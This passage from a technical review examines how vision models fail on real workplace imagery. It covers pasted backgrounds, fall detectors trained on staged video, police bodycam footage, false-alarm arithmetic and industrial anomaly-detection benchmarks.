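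The team also tried giving a classifier the parts of the scene that define each activity, such as the positions of a person's joints and of a book or screen. The best score rose from 56.7% to 62.8% for reading and from 66.1% to about 77% for sitting, but for drinking it reached only 57.3%, below the 61.7% of an ordinary network. Locating these parts evidently isn't enough when the label depends on a slight difference in how they relate.

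### Likely and unlikely scenes

*ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) tested five object detectors with the cut-and-paste method and graded how well each background suited the object. The objects came from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with labels for 80 kinds of object.

They defined a good match as an object and a scene that often occur together. To count the pairings, they ran another detector, YOLO-World, over about 1.8 million pictures from Places365, a collection sorted into 365 kinds of scene. They then calculated the normalised pointwise mutual information, or NPMI, of each object o and scene p:

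NPMI(o, p) = log₂[P(o, p) / (P(o) × P(p))] ÷ [−log₂ P(o, p)]

P(o) is the share of pictures that contain the object, P(p) is the share that show the scene, and P(o, p) is the share that do both. Suppose 5% of pictures contain a truck, 2% show a loading dock, and 1% show a loading dock with a truck. If trucks and loading docks were unrelated, they would appear together in 0.1% of pictures. They appear together ten times as often, which gives an NPMI of 0.5. A value of 0 means the object and scene are unrelated, 1 means they always occur together, and −1 means they never do. Pizza scores 0.87 with pizzerias, about 0 with indoor pubs and −0.18 with Zen gardens.

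YOLO-World's mistakes affect the measure. If the detector tends to miss pizzas in gardens, pizzas and gardens will seem less compatible than they are. Zlotnikov and colleagues recalculated the scores using each of the five tested detectors instead, and found correlations of 0.68 to 0.78 with the original scores.

The main test used 1,079 photographs, each containing a single object. The team pasted each object onto 30 natural backgrounds, ranging from badly to well matched, and compared the results with those on the original photographs.

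| Detector | Missed objects | False reports | All reports | Average precision, as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | +90% | −61% | −44% | 81% |
| D-FINE | +152% | −33% | −31% | 87% |
| Faster R-CNN | +227% | −42% | −35% | 89% |
| RF-DETR | +184% | −53% | −43% | 78% |
| YOLO26M | +159% | −48% | −36% | 93% |

Average precision leaves out much of the harm. Faster R-CNN had the largest rise in missed objects but kept 89% of its average precision. This is partly because a large percentage rise in a small number of misses only slightly reduces the number of objects found. For example, if a detector misses 5 objects in 100 and misses then rise by 227%, it misses about 16. The number it finds falls from 95 to 84, a loss of 12%. An employer who relies on the detector to notice people near a machine should care more about the tripling of misses than the 12% loss.

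The fall in false reports is less informative because the researchers chose backgrounds with no detectable objects, which left less in the new pictures for a detector to mislabel.

To find out why the detectors missed objects, Zlotnikov and colleagues ran a larger version of the experiment with 4,952 photographs, tracking one object in each. They checked whether the detector produced any box roughly matching the object, even with only 1% confidence. On the worst-matched fifth of backgrounds, the share of objects with such a box fell by 22.5%. Where a box existed on both the old and the new background, its confidence fell by only 3.3%. Lowering the alarm threshold therefore recovers some of the missed objects, but for many others the detector produces no matching box.

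Performance improved only up to a point as object and scene matched better. The loss of candidate boxes shrank to 3.6% in the middle fifth, where object and scene co-occur slightly less often than chance predicts, then grew to 9.9% in the best-matched fifth. Zlotnikov and colleagues conjecture that detectors learn a narrow range of lighting, size and arrangement for familiar scenes, and that a pasted object falls outside it. Another possible reason is that the backgrounds had no detectable objects of their own, since a street without cars or people is unusual.

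The team looked for the same pattern in unaltered COCO photographs. They labeled the setting of each picture with a scene classifier and divided 36,335 object-scene pairs into fifths by NPMI. Compared with the middle fifth, detectors missed 29% to 66% more objects in the least compatible fifth and 8% to 23% more in the most compatible. Pasting can't have caused these differences, so they support the results from the pasted images. They don't prove that the scenes were responsible, because this wasn't a controlled experiment and objects in unusual places may also be smaller, more crowded or of different kinds.

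Some of the other tests changed the object's size or position within the same scene. Shrinking the object raised misses by 106% on average, while moving it raised them by 16%. In footage from a camera mounted high above a building site, the small size of distant workers may well matter as much as unfamiliar scenery.

### Training a detector on altered pictures

Zlotnikov and colleagues also retrained YOLO26M on COCO's 118,000 training photographs plus about 11,000 altered ones, once for each of eight kinds of alteration, including swapped backgrounds, rotation and shrinking. They tested the retrained models on 990 held-out photographs. On unaltered photographs, average precision rose from 87.7% to between 88.8% and 90.4%, and missed objects fell by 9% to 22%.

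For each of the nine models, average precision written as a decimal and missed objects per image add up to exactly 1, so one figure appears to have been derived from the other and the two are not independent signs of improvement. The retrained models also made 22% to 36% more reports. With swapped backgrounds, reports rose by 36% while missed objects fell by only 0.022 per image. Most of the extra reports must therefore be something other than newly found labelled objects, such as false reports, duplicates or real objects that nobody had labelled, so a supervisor might find the retrained detector noisier.

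Training on pictures with swapped backgrounds also helped only a little with swapped backgrounds, the problem it was meant to address. On such pictures, the ordinary model kept 34.6% of its usual average precision, and the model trained on them kept 38.5%. This test was evidently harder than the main one, in which YOLO26M kept 93%. Training on rotated pictures helped much more with rotated objects, raising the share of precision kept from 59.4% to 82.3%.

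The paper reports that training on swapped backgrounds also improved performance on the other alterations by 11.3 points, but the two averages it compares cover different tests. The ordinary model's average includes the swapped-background test, on which every model did badly, while the retrained model's average leaves it out. On the four alterations common to both, the ordinary model averages 87.2% and the retrained model 88.0%, a gain of less than one point.

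### Why inspection methods react differently

Odd surroundings made the COCO detectors miss objects, but they can make software that inspects products report faults that aren't there. This software usually learns only from pictures of good parts and flags whatever looks unusual, which may include the background.

In *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision*, Diaz-Bone, Caraballo and colleagues (2026) tested this on MVTec, a set of product photographs on which recent methods score close to 100%. They replaced the plain backgrounds behind ten kinds of object, including bottles, pills and screws, with random textures, and left the objects and their defects unchanged. The average scores of six inspection methods fell by roughly 2 to 17 points. The backgrounds produced spurious signals, especially in the corners of the pictures.

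The size of the drop varied widely between methods. On pills, Reverse Distillation fell from 97.2 to 63.1, while U-Flow fell only from 99.2 to 98.6. PatchCore had the highest average on the original pictures, slightly ahead of U-Flow, but U-Flow led by seven points on the new backgrounds. A factory that chose its software by the original scores could easily have chosen the wrong method.

### Familiar surroundings without the object

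Researchers can also remove the object and keep the surroundings. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* tests whether a vision-language model reports a named object when asked about a picture that shows only what usually accompanies it. The model wrongly reported the object in 61.2% of pictures where it was masked out, 64.8% where software had painted over it, and 56.0% of photographs that contained a typical companion but not the object, such as water without a boat.

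The model was probably LLaVA-1.6-7B, which the paper uses in its next comparison. It is a small model from January 2024, so these rates may not be typical of current systems.

Each set of pictures also has a weakness. In the painted-over pictures, the shape of the hole can be a clue to the missing object, as when a boat leaves a boat-shaped hole. When the researchers checked a sample of these pictures with a separate detector, it still found the object in about 20% of them, though the surroundings may have misled this detector too. If all those objects were there and the model reported every one, it would still have been wrong on about 56% of the remaining pictures. For the photographs with a companion, the researchers chose the companion most strongly linked to errors, so an average companion would probably mislead the model less.

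Another comparison covers two newer models, Qwen3-VL-8B (November 2025) and Qwen3.5-9B (February 2026). Its 6,332 examples are sorted by whether the object and its usual companion are present.

| Model | Object missed, companion present | Object missed, companion absent | Absent object reported, companion present | Absent object reported, companion absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 40% | 48% | 68% | 55% |
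| Qwen3-VL-8B | 30% | 35% | 54% | 42% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 39% | 38% | 53% | 42% |

The companion raised false reports by 11 to 13 points in all three models. Its absence raised misses by 8 points in LLaVA and 5 in Qwen3-VL, but not in Qwen3.5. The four groups contain different photographs, so other differences may have contributed. The models reported absent objects in 42% to 55% of pictures without the companion, so most of their false reports must have some other cause, and the 56% to 65% in the first test can't all be due to the surroundings.

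Misses in unusual surroundings and false reports in familiar ones could have the same cause. A model that has learned how often an object appears in a given scene can use the scene as evidence. Suppose 98% of heads on building sites in the training pictures have helmets, compared with 10% of heads in offices. A camera on a site records a blurred bare head, whose pixels are five times as likely to come from a bare head as from a helmet. The scene gives odds of 49 to 1 in favour of a helmet. Dividing by 5 for the pixels leaves 9.8 to 1, so the model reports a helmet with 91% confidence. In an office, the model misses a blurred helmet even when the pixels are five times as likely to come from a helmet as from a bare head, because its confidence in a helmet is only 36%.

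If the training frequencies also hold where the camera is used, this calculation is correct and reduces the total number of errors over many blurred heads. But safety systems often have to detect that something is missing from its usual place, such as a helmet on a building site or a guard on a machine. In those cases the familiar surroundings count as evidence against a violation and make the classifier more likely to miss one, which is more dangerous than a false alarm.

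### Whether the altered pictures are too artificial

A common objection to cut-and-paste experiments is that no camera would record such pictures. A model might fail because of a hard edge, a missing shadow or light from the wrong direction, and real worksite footage would not contain these editing faults.

The ResNet-50 figures partly support the objection, because replacing a background with another of the same class reduced accuracy more than the further change to a misleading class did. Pasting does not explain that further loss, though, since both sets of images contained pasted objects. Similarly, all the objects in ContextShift went through the same pasting procedure, so pasting alone should reduce accuracy about as much in a well-matched scene as in a badly matched one.

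That reply depends on the pasting flaws being equally visible in every scene. An object photographed under a lamp may match the lighting in another room better than the lighting in a sunny field, and the field may also be a less likely scene for it. Zlotnikov and colleagues softened the edges of the cut-outs and adjusted their brightness by up to 15%, which would not remove a large difference in lighting. They also repeated the test with five levels of blending, from a raw paste to heavy smoothing. The losses varied in size, but the pattern across scenes stayed much the same.

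In another check, they graded the scenes by how similar their names were in wording to the object's name, which has nothing to do with appearance. The pattern across grades disappeared, as it should have, but misses still rose by up to 126%. The link with co-occurrence therefore looks real, but pasting may have caused some of the overall rise in misses.

Commissioned photographs avoid pasted edges, but they are still staged. Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari argue in *A New Dataset Based on Images Taken by Blind People* (2023) that hired photographers, including ObjectNet's, take contrived pictures that lack some of the problems of real use. Their test set has 8,900 photographs that blind people took to find out what was in front of them. Of the 7,147 with quality ratings, 5,193 had at least one flaw, most often poor framing or blur. The 100 ImageNet classifiers they tested struggled with the flawed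 pictures. Body-worn cameras at work produce the same flaws, which are missing from experiments that change only the background of a clear photograph.

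## Models trained on acted video, tested on genuine footage

Training videos for fall detectors usually show healthy volunteers falling on purpose in a laboratory, because filming frail people until one of them falls would be hard to justify. *OmniFall* (Schneider, Marinov and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models trained on such videos recognise genuine accidents. The people, places, cameras and ways of falling all differ between the training and test videos, so the test shows the total loss of accuracy but not how much each difference contributes.

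### Eight staged datasets and 818 accidents

Schneider and colleagues combined eight public datasets, which together contain 14 hours of footage of 101 volunteers, not counting extra camera angles of the same scene. The datasets had incompatible labels, so ten annotators relabelled everything frame by frame, using 16 categories such as walking, falling and lying. For genuine accidents, the team selected 818 videos from OOPS, a collection of web clips in which something goes wrong, and set aside 70% of them for testing.

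They then fine-tuned VideoMAE, a pretrained video network, separately on seven of the eight staged datasets. They left out the eighth because it has only one volunteer, so there would be nobody new to test on. Each model classified short clips from the held-out part of its own dataset and from the accident videos. The table gives both results as percentages, with the accident videos second. "Fallen" means the person is on the ground after a fall.

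| Training set | Fall: sensitivity | Fall: specificity | Fall: F1 | Fallen: sensitivity | Fallen: specificity | Fallen: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMDFall | 91.2 → 51.1 | 99.3 → 86.9 | 93.0 → 52.3 | 92.0 → 10.0 | 98.7 → 98.7 | 90.9 → 16.6 |
| UP-Fall | 57.9 → 9.5 | 99.8 → 99.6 | 72.9 → 16.9 | 40.4 → 1.6 | 99.8 → 99.8 | 57.1 → 3.2 |
| Le2i | 100 → 56.8 | 100 → 94.8 | 100 → 58.8 | 100 → 50.5 | 99.5 → 86.7 | 97.7 → 33.1 |
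| GMDCSA24 | 76.5 → 37.8 | 93.4 → 96.7 | 74.3 → 47.0 | 76.5 → 12.3 | 100 → 97.7 | 86.7 → 17.7 |
| EDF | 100 → 15.6 | 100 → 98.6 | 100 → 24.8 | 65.0 → 18.9 | 100 → 94.8 | 78.8 → 21.0 |
| OCCU | 100 → 8.7 | 97.7 → 98.4 | 94.1 → 14.5 | 100 → 1.5 | 100 → 98.9 | 100 → 2.7 |
| CaucaFall | 100 → 8.0 | 94.7 → 98.9 | 90.0 → 13.8 | 100 → 11.2 | 100 → 97.7 | 100 → 16.2 |

Most of the loss was in sensitivity, which dropped by 39 to 92 points for falls. Specificity for falls dropped by at most 12 points and rose in three models. The CMDFall model's score for the fallen state dropped from 90.9 to 16.6 with no change in specificity. The models mainly missed accidents that didn't resemble the acted ones.

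A modest drop in specificity can mean many more false alarms. The CMDFall model wrongly detected a fall in 0.7% of harmless clips from its own dataset but in 13.1% of those from the accident videos, about 19 times as often. The Le2i model had a similar problem with the fallen state.

Some of the perfect scores on staged video come from tests on very few people. EDF and OCCU, for example, have only five volunteers each, and the standard split reserves one of the five for testing.

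F1 also depends on what share of the test clips show a fall, which can be calculated from a model's F1, sensitivity and specificity. By this calculation, falls made up about one in eight clips in CMDFall's own test but nearly one in four of the accident clips. Had falls made up one in eight of the accident clips too, the CMDFall model's F1 on them would have been about 42 instead of 52.3, so the higher share of falls hides part of the model's decline. The other six models' results imply that falls made up about one in eight of their accident clips, so Schneider and colleagues apparently scored the CMDFall model on a different selection. This makes its F1 a poor basis for ranking it against the others.

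### Fallen or lying down

Schneider and colleagues define "fallen" as being on the ground or a mattress after a fall, and "lying" as resting after lying down intentionally. The two can look identical. A man stretched out beside a ladder may have fallen off it or be taking a nap, and the right label depends on what happened earlier. A detector that can't separate these cases will miss people who are unable to get up, or raise an alarm whenever somebody lies down to rest.

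The clips in these tests are 16 frames long, or about two seconds. If someone has been on the ground for a minute, a clip from the middle of that minute does not show the fall. The model then has to rely on indirect signs, such as a twisted posture or an overturned ladder.

Staged videos contain few examples of those signs because volunteers tend to stand up as soon as they land. This shortage can't be the whole explanation, because UP-Fall includes long stretches of volunteers on the ground after a fall, and the model trained on it found only 1.6% of the fallen people in the accident videos. UP-Fall comes from a single laboratory, so the model had little chance to learn what fallen people look like anywhere else.

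The team also tested two vision-language models, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B, without training them on falls (zero-shot). The prompt listed the 16 labels but did not define them. On the accident videos, the models reached F1 scores of 67.8 and 68.0 for falls, but only 29.2 and 31.0 for the fallen state. On UP-Fall, they labelled 95% to 97% of fallen people as "lying".

That answer is defensible in ordinary English, since a person who has fallen over is usually lying down. When the researchers added definitions to the prompt for a basic version of Qwen3-VL, its F1 for the fallen state rose from 21.6 to about 45, slightly above the 42.3 of the best VideoMAE model trained without accident videos. Schneider and colleagues conclude that recognising the fallen state requires task-specific training, but this result suggests that the missing definition caused part of the problem. Even with definitions,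 Qwen3-VL missed more than 60% of the fallen people. Both models are small and date from 2025, so the scores may understate what current systems can do.

### Pooled and generated training videos

Training a single VideoMAE model on all eight staged datasets raised F1 on the accidents to 61.2 for falls and 39.4 for the fallen state. The model detected many more falls, with sensitivity rising from 51.1% to 77.6%, but it also raised more false alarms, as the F1 score implies that specificity dropped to about 78%. CMDFall alone supplies about 50 of the pool's 62 hours, counting every camera angle, so the added variety probably mattered more than the added footage.

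Schneider and colleagues then generated 12,000 five-second clips with Wan 2.2, a model that produces video from text. They varied the people's age and build, the place, the camera position and the cause of the fall, and included scenes of people who stay on the ground. Wan 2.2 tended to show people smiling as they fell, so the team had to ask for startled or panicked faces.

| Training videos | Fall F1 on accidents | Fallen F1 on accidents |
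|---|---|---|
| CMDFall | 52.3 | 16.6 |
| All eight staged datasets | 61.2 | 39.4 |
| Generated clips | 64.2 | 42.3 |
| Staged and generated | 65.6 | 41.0 |
| Staged, generated and some accident videos | 76.0 | 53.6 |

Training on the generated clips worked slightly better than training on the staged ones, and combining the two helped little. Adding the roughly 80 accident videos reserved for training raised the fall score by another ten points. Those videos come from the same web collection as the test videos, so the model may have benefited from seeing the same style of filming as well as genuine falls.

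### An ordinary day without a fall

The accident videos differ from operational footage. Many show spectacular falls, such as those during sports or from a height, and the team kept only clips in which the fall was clearly visible. A stumble at the far end of a corridor is probably harder to detect, although a fixed camera is steadier than a phone. The clips also can't show how often a model would raise an alarm on a day when nobody fell.

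In *Asking a Multimodal LLM Whether Someone Fell*, Junca and Junca (2026) measured false alarms over 76 hours of ordinary life in one occupied room. Marcos and Mauro Junca work for Senecta, which is developing a thermal-camera fall monitor. They used thermal videos of staged laboratory falls to build two simple detectors: a rule that reacts when a warm shape drops quickly and stays down, and a classifier trained on measurements of the shape.

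| Detector | Laboratory falls found | False alarms on harmless laboratory clips | Ordinary clips flagged in the room | False alarms per day in the room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 94% | 1.1% | 76 of 395 | 23.9 |
| Trained classifier | 100% | 1.1% | 45 of 395 | 14.2 |

At the laboratory rate of 1.1%, each detector would have raised about 1.4 false alarms a day in the room. They actually raised 10 and 17 times as many. Here the staged data led to a loss of specificity, whereas most of the OmniFall models lost sensitivity. Part of the rise may come from how the clips were selected, because the system saves a clip only after detecting either noise with movement or a large movement. The sample was also small, with only one room.

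Junca and Junca gave the same clips to Gemini 3.8 Flash, a vision-language model. It raised no false alarms on the 395 ordinary clips, but caught only four of the nine falls the authors staged in front of the camera. Their prompt included an instruction, written for a camera behind a bed, not to count people who go out of view. When they removed it, the model caught all nine falls, but also classified both deliberate lie-downs as falls. It still raised no false alarms on a sample of 73 ordinary clips.

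Acting affected this model too. In the laboratory clips, it recognised 77% of falls when the clip ended with the volunteer still on the floor, and 62% when the volunteer had already got up. When it missed a fall, its explanation often described a controlled movement, such as crouching or kneeling. These descriptions may have been partly right, since the volunteers were falling on purpose.

### From photographs to video

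Work footage shows people who are blurred, far away or at awkward angles, and video compression removes fine detail. Unlike a photographer, a fixed camera can't retake an unclear picture.

Ju and Reibman (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of Hand Pose and Shadow on Hand-washing Action Recognition*, used computer-generated images of hands to isolate the effects of angle and lighting. They trained a small image classifier to distinguish five handwashing movements, all shown at one standard angle without shadow, then tested it on hands rotated by up to 90 degrees in either direction. Accuracy stayed high for small rotations, dropped sharply beyond a certain angle and approached zero at the largest ones. Darker shadows lowered accuracy and made the sharp drop come at smaller angles, while the size of the shadow mattered less. Real hands and cameras vary in more ways than this, so the angles at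 which accuracy fell are unlikely to carry over to a food-processing line.

Junca and Junca simulated the loss of detail at a distance by averaging blocks of pixels in their laboratory videos. Gemini 3.8 Flash detected 69% of the falls at 32 by 24 pixels, 48% at 16 by 12, and 34% at 8 by 6. At the lowest resolution, the model far more often described the person as leaving the picture, because a few warm blocks near the bottom look much the same in both cases.

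A classifier's output can also change from one frame to the next while the scene looks the same to a person. Shankar, Dave and colleagues collected 57,897 frames from two video datasets for *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?* (2019), in 3,139 groups that human experts had checked for similarity. Across many classifiers pretrained on ImageNet, the small differences between frames lowered accuracy by a median of 16 percentage points on one dataset and 10 on the other. Three object detectors lost a median of 14 points of average precision, because they misnamed objects and misplaced the boxes around them. These models are old, so the size of the effect in current models is uncertain.

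Large hosted models can also give different answers for the same video. Junca and Junca sent 1,001 laboratory clips to Gemini 3.8 Flash twice, with the same prompt and the setting for random variation at zero. The answer changed on 41 clips, nearly all of which showed falls. Counting a fall whenever the model detected one in either run raised sensitivity from 67% to 72% without adding false alarms on the main set of harmless clips.

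### Police body cameras

Police body camera footage of real work has all of these problems, and several research groups published tests on such footage in 2026. *EgoPolice* (Gonzalez Saez-Diez, Chung and colleagues, 2026) provides second-by-second labels for public recordings of police encounters with civilians. According to Princeton Engineering's *AI tools can miss the mark on police bodycam footage*, the dataset contains 185 hours from three US states and the District of Columbia. Thirty-three students noted whether an officer ran, handcuffed someone, drew a weapon or gave medical help.

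The researchers tested 12 models. On one-minute clips, the most accurate models got basic details right about 77% of the time and the least accurate 11%. Gonzalez Saez-Diez and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the best but still struggled to recognise a drawn weapon. Overall accuracy doesn't measure how many drawn weapons a model misses, which a reviewer looking for weapons would need to know.

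Olga Russakovsky, who led the study, attributes the errors to training on video that is staged, well lit and clear. That is plausible, but the study compared finished models and did not vary their training data. Fast camera movement and crowded scenes could cause errors however a model was trained. The models that Princeton Engineering names date from 2025 or earlier, and the team did not test the specialised products that some police departments already use.

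Sampling can also cause models to miss details. In *BodyCam-VQA*, Gupta, Alex and colleagues (2026) worked with Axon, a body-camera maker, and took one frame per second from 359 one-minute clips from Chicago, so a gun visible for half a second could fall between two frames. They found that vision-language models often overlook important details in such footage, and tried having a model answer specific questions after writing a first summary. In one example, the first summary described a single officer, but when asked about others, the model reported several.

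*From Weapons to Events* (Mustafa and Husain, 2026) tested newer models on 27 public recordings from British police, totalling 118 minutes. The models had to list events such as handcuffing or the use of a Taser, with start and end times. An event counted as correct if its type matched the annotators' label and its time overlapped sufficiently with theirs. Gemini 3.1 Pro, with GPT-5 to standardise its labels, had an F1 of 60.6, and 14.2% of the events it reported were unsupported by the recordings. The researchers' own combination of models did slightly better, with an F1 of 63.1 and 13.6% of events unsupported. For the weakest system, 29.5% of reported events were unsupported.

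All the systems did worse on long recordings than on short ones, and worst on three recordings dominated by shouting or crowd noise, where F1 was between 38 and 50. These groups are too small for precise comparisons, and Mustafa and Husain call the collection a pilot set. News outlets published 24 of the 27 recordings, so severe incidents are overrepresented, and the footage or reports about it may have been in the models' training data. An F1 near 60 also can't be compared directly with the 77% from Princeton, because this F1 score counts wrong timing as an error.

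### From frames to alarms

Even a low error rate per frame can produce many false alarms when hazards are rare. Suppose a classifier checks one frame a second from a loading bay for ten hours, and 36 of the 36,000 frames show a hazard. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, the classifier flags about 32 of the hazardous frames and about 360 of the 35,964 harmless ones. Its precision is 32 ÷ 392, or about 8%. Perfect sensitivity would raise precision only to 9%, whereas a specificity of 99.9% would raise it to 47%.

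Monitoring software can merge a run of flagged frames into one alert, so the number of alerts depends on how the errors are spread over time. If the 360 false flags occur at random, few are next to each other, and the operator gets about 356 false alerts. If they come from a reflection that looks like a person for 30 seconds at a time, the operator gets 12. If the hazard is a single 36-second incident and the software ignores short gaps, it adds one true alert in either case. Precision in the second case is again about 8% (one alert in 13), but an operator can check 13 alerts in a shift far more easily than 357.

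Missed frames can cluster too. A classifier that misses 10% of hazardous frames at random will almost certainly flag part of a 36-second incident. But a classifier that fails whenever a person is partly behind a shelf can miss a whole incident and still flag 90% of hazardous frames overall.

A common remedy is to raise an alert only after three flagged frames in a row. If errors were independent, the chance of three false flags in a row would be 0.01³, or one in a million, and the loading bay would produce a false alert about once in 28 shifts. But neighbouring frames share the same background and lighting, so many errors probably last longer than three frames. The rule would not filter out false flags caused by a reflection that lasts 30 seconds, for example.

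In the room that Junca and Junca monitored, their noise and movement trigger fired 3,769 times in about 98 hours, but only 543 of those firings started a new episode. Most of the others were merged into an episode already under way.

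## Tests on factory and warehouse images

Scores on the best-known inspection dataset are a poor guide to scores on other inspection images, even though a factory line should be one of the easiest workplaces for an image classifier. The camera is fixed, the lighting rarely changes, and every picture shows the same product in roughly the same position.

### Learning what good parts look like

Anomaly detectors for inspection are programs that learn only from good parts. Researchers favour them because nobody can list every kind of defect in advance.

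PatchCore, a widely used anomaly detector, compares new pictures with its training pictures. A pretrained network turns each small patch of each training picture into a list of numbers describing its appearance, and the software stores a representative selection of these lists. For a new picture, it measures how far each patch is from the most similar stored patch. The largest distance becomes the picture's score, and the software labels the picture defective if the score is above a threshold. Some other detectors use a network trained to reconstruct good parts and flag regions that it reconstructs badly. With either method, a harmless novelty can raise the score as much as a scratch does, which is why the new backgrounds that Diaz-Bone and colleagues put behind MVTec's products caused trouble.

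MVTec AD dates from 2019 and has 3,629 training pictures and 1,725 test pictures of 15 kinds of object and material. Its makers damaged real objects by hand in a laboratory and photographed them in controlled, aligned positions. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) write in *SuperAD* that most defects in such datasets are large and near the centre of the picture, and that the lighting often stays the same. Under these conditions, almost anything unfamiliar in a picture is a defect. By 2024 the best methods had an AUROC above 99.9% on MVTec AD.

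Research habits may have raised the scores further. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (Baitieva, Bouaouni et al., 2025) reports that many researchers decide when to stop training by checking results on the test pictures, or report only the best result from a training run. On VAD, a dataset from a real production line, the detector SimpleNet had an AUROC of 68.4% after 160 passes through the training data, but 82.5% when training stopped after about 12. Baitieva and colleagues chose that stopping point properly, using separate pictures that included defects. Choosing it with the test pictures can raise the score in ways that would not carry over to a factory.

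### How many good parts a detector can clear

Baitieva and colleagues at Valeo, a car-parts maker, and Intel tested eight anomaly detectors on eight datasets other than MVTec AD. Besides AUROC, they used an industry measure called PG2, which is the share of good parts a detector clears when its threshold is set to miss 2% of defective parts. Human inspectors have to check every part that isn't cleared, so PG2 shows how much work the detector saves.

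On VAD, PatchCore had the highest AUROC of the eight, 88.0%, but its PG2 was only 16.5%. In a batch of 10,000 parts with 100 defective, inspectors would still have to check about 8,360.

AUROC can be high while PG2 is low because a few difficult defects determine the threshold. Suppose 90% of defective parts score above every good part, while the other 10% have the same spread of scores as good parts. The AUROC is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 95%. To miss only 2% of all defective parts, the detector has to flag 80% of the difficult ones. Any threshold low enough to do that also flags 80% of the good parts, so PG2 is 20%.

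| Dataset | Source of defects | Includes missing or wrongly assembled parts | PatchCore AUROC | PatchCore PG2 | Best PG2 of the eight detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTAD | Production | No | 95.5% | 67.3% | 71.5% |
| MPDD | Production | No | 94.9% | 66.1% | 82.8% |
| SensumSODF | Production | No | 93.2% | 45.0% | 54.7% |
| Real-IAD, 8 categories | Laboratory | No | 91.4% | 39.0% | 46.3% |
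| VisA | Laboratory | No | 90.3% | 56.3% | 67.4% |
| VAD | Production | Yes | 88.0% | 16.5% | 27.6% |
| VIADUCT, 12 categories | Production, or modelled on it | Yes | 86.5% | 49.6% | 53.5% |
| LOCO | Laboratory | Yes | 84.2% | 23.7% | 30.4% |

The table does not show that laboratory defects are easier to detect than production defects. PatchCore's three highest AUROCs are all on production datasets, and its lowest is on LOCO, whose defects come from a laboratory. *FATE* (2026) describes a newer method that reaches 98.3% on MPDD, a production dataset of metal parts.

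The three datasets at the bottom of the table all include missing or wrongly assembled parts. They also had the three lowest AUROCs for six of the other seven detectors, all but SimpleNet. The detector MMR has the same four scores on LOCO as PatchCore, which looks like a copying error. The pattern is weaker for PG2, because PatchCore cleared more good parts on VIADUCT than on SensumSODF or Real-IAD. VAD also has more than 20 kinds of defect, while most recent datasets have four or five.

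The main test used images shrunk to 256 by 256 pixels, which accounts for some of the low scores. At 512 by 512, PatchCore's PG2 rose from 39.0% to 56.6% on Real-IAD, which has many small defects, but only from 16.5% to 21.0% on VAD.

Training on real defects didn't solve the problem on VAD either. Two detectors designed to learn from defects were trained on 1,000 defective examples and had AUROCs of 88.6% and 89.0%, about the same as PatchCore, which was trained on none. The two detectors' PG2 scores were 21.3% and 12.5%.

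Production data also contain labelling mistakes. Human inspectors can miss up to a quarter of some kinds of defect, so some defective parts are labelled good and end up in the training pictures. *FATE* notes unidentified defects in the official training pictures for one BTAD product. When Baitieva and colleagues replaced 16% of the good training pictures with defective ones, PatchCore's average AUROC on three datasets fell from 89.2% to 84.7%.

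### Parts that are missing or in the wrong place

Inspection researchers call a defect logical if it breaks a rule about which parts a product should have, how many, or where. MVTec also made the LOCO dataset, to test for such defects in five products. One is a tray with 15 compartments, each of which should hold exactly one pushpin. Another is a juice bottle whose fruit label should match the juice.

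PatchCore is badly suited to these rules. If a bottle of orange juice has a cherry label, every patch of the image may still match one from a good bottle, because some good bottles contain orange juice and others have cherry labels. As with a crop of a bare head in the canteen, the evidence needed to judge the patch is elsewhere in the scene.

Newer methods identify a product's components and compare their arrangement with that in good examples. In *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies*, Efe and Temizel (2026) report AUROCs on LOCO's logical defects of 97.7% for one such method, CSAD, and 96.4% for another, SALAD. They then randomly darkened some of the test pictures, zoomed out on others and left the rest unchanged. Neither change affects which parts are present, but CSAD's AUROC fell to 68.1% and SALAD's to 62.3%. Both methods still base their scores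 partly on distance from the good training pictures, and many altered pictures of good products scored higher than a typical defect.

Efe and Temizel's own system avoids that comparison. A person describes the product, a language model lists 20 ways to violate the description, and an image editor applies these to pictures of good products. People remove the failed edits, and a classifier then learns to distinguish the edited pictures from the originals. Each pair has nearly the same lighting and camera position, so neither helps much in telling the two pictures apart. The system's AUROC was 94.9% on the original test pictures and 94.1% on the mixed set. Without changes in brightness or zoom during training, the figures were 93.2% and 92.5%. All the changes were simulated, and Efe and Temizel make no claim about real ones.

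In *VID-AD*, Nakata, Zou and colleagues (2026) photographed real changes in background, lighting and focus. They set ten sets of rules for arranging objects, such as three oranges and two kiwifruits, and photographed correct and incorrect arrangements on three backgrounds, in low light and out of focus. The anomaly detector PatchCore had an average AUROC between 40% and 48%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

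The rules themselves were probably the main difficulty, although Nakata and colleagues attribute such failures largely to visual distractions. PatchCore did worst on the plain white background, and each detector was trained and tested on pictures taken under the same condition. PatchCore may even rate a picture as more normal when an object is missing, because fewer patches could look unusual.

As an alternative, the team had a small vision-language model describe each picture, then compared the description with descriptions of correct arrangements. This method's average AUROC was between 81% and 85% under every condition. The prompts specified which properties to describe, such as number or position, whereas PatchCore received only pictures. Some of the gain therefore comes from information about the rules that people supplied.

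A 2025 competition tested whether systems could detect LOCO's defects when given only one to eight defect-free pictures of each product. *From Benchmarks to Reality* (Heckler-Kram, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winner, which combined several large pretrained models, had an average F1 score of 93.6. An older method called WinCLIP scored 78.0, only 0.7 points above a random model's 77.3. A system can score 77.3 by flagging every picture if about 63% of them show defects. The organisers could not rule out that the pretrained models had already been trained on LOCO.

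### Changed lighting and harder defects

MVTec AD 2, the successor to MVTec AD, contains images of eight new products, each photographed under at least four lighting conditions. The products include transparent vials, shiny cans, and heaps of rice and walnuts. Some of the plastic fragments in the rice cover less than 0.1% of the picture. MVTec keeps the correct answers for the main test secret and limits how often researchers can submit results, which makes it harder to tune a method to the test.

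The main score is pixel-level F1, so a detector has to mark the exact area of each defect. This is a much stricter test than deciding whether a part is defective, and the scores cannot be compared with AUROC scores.

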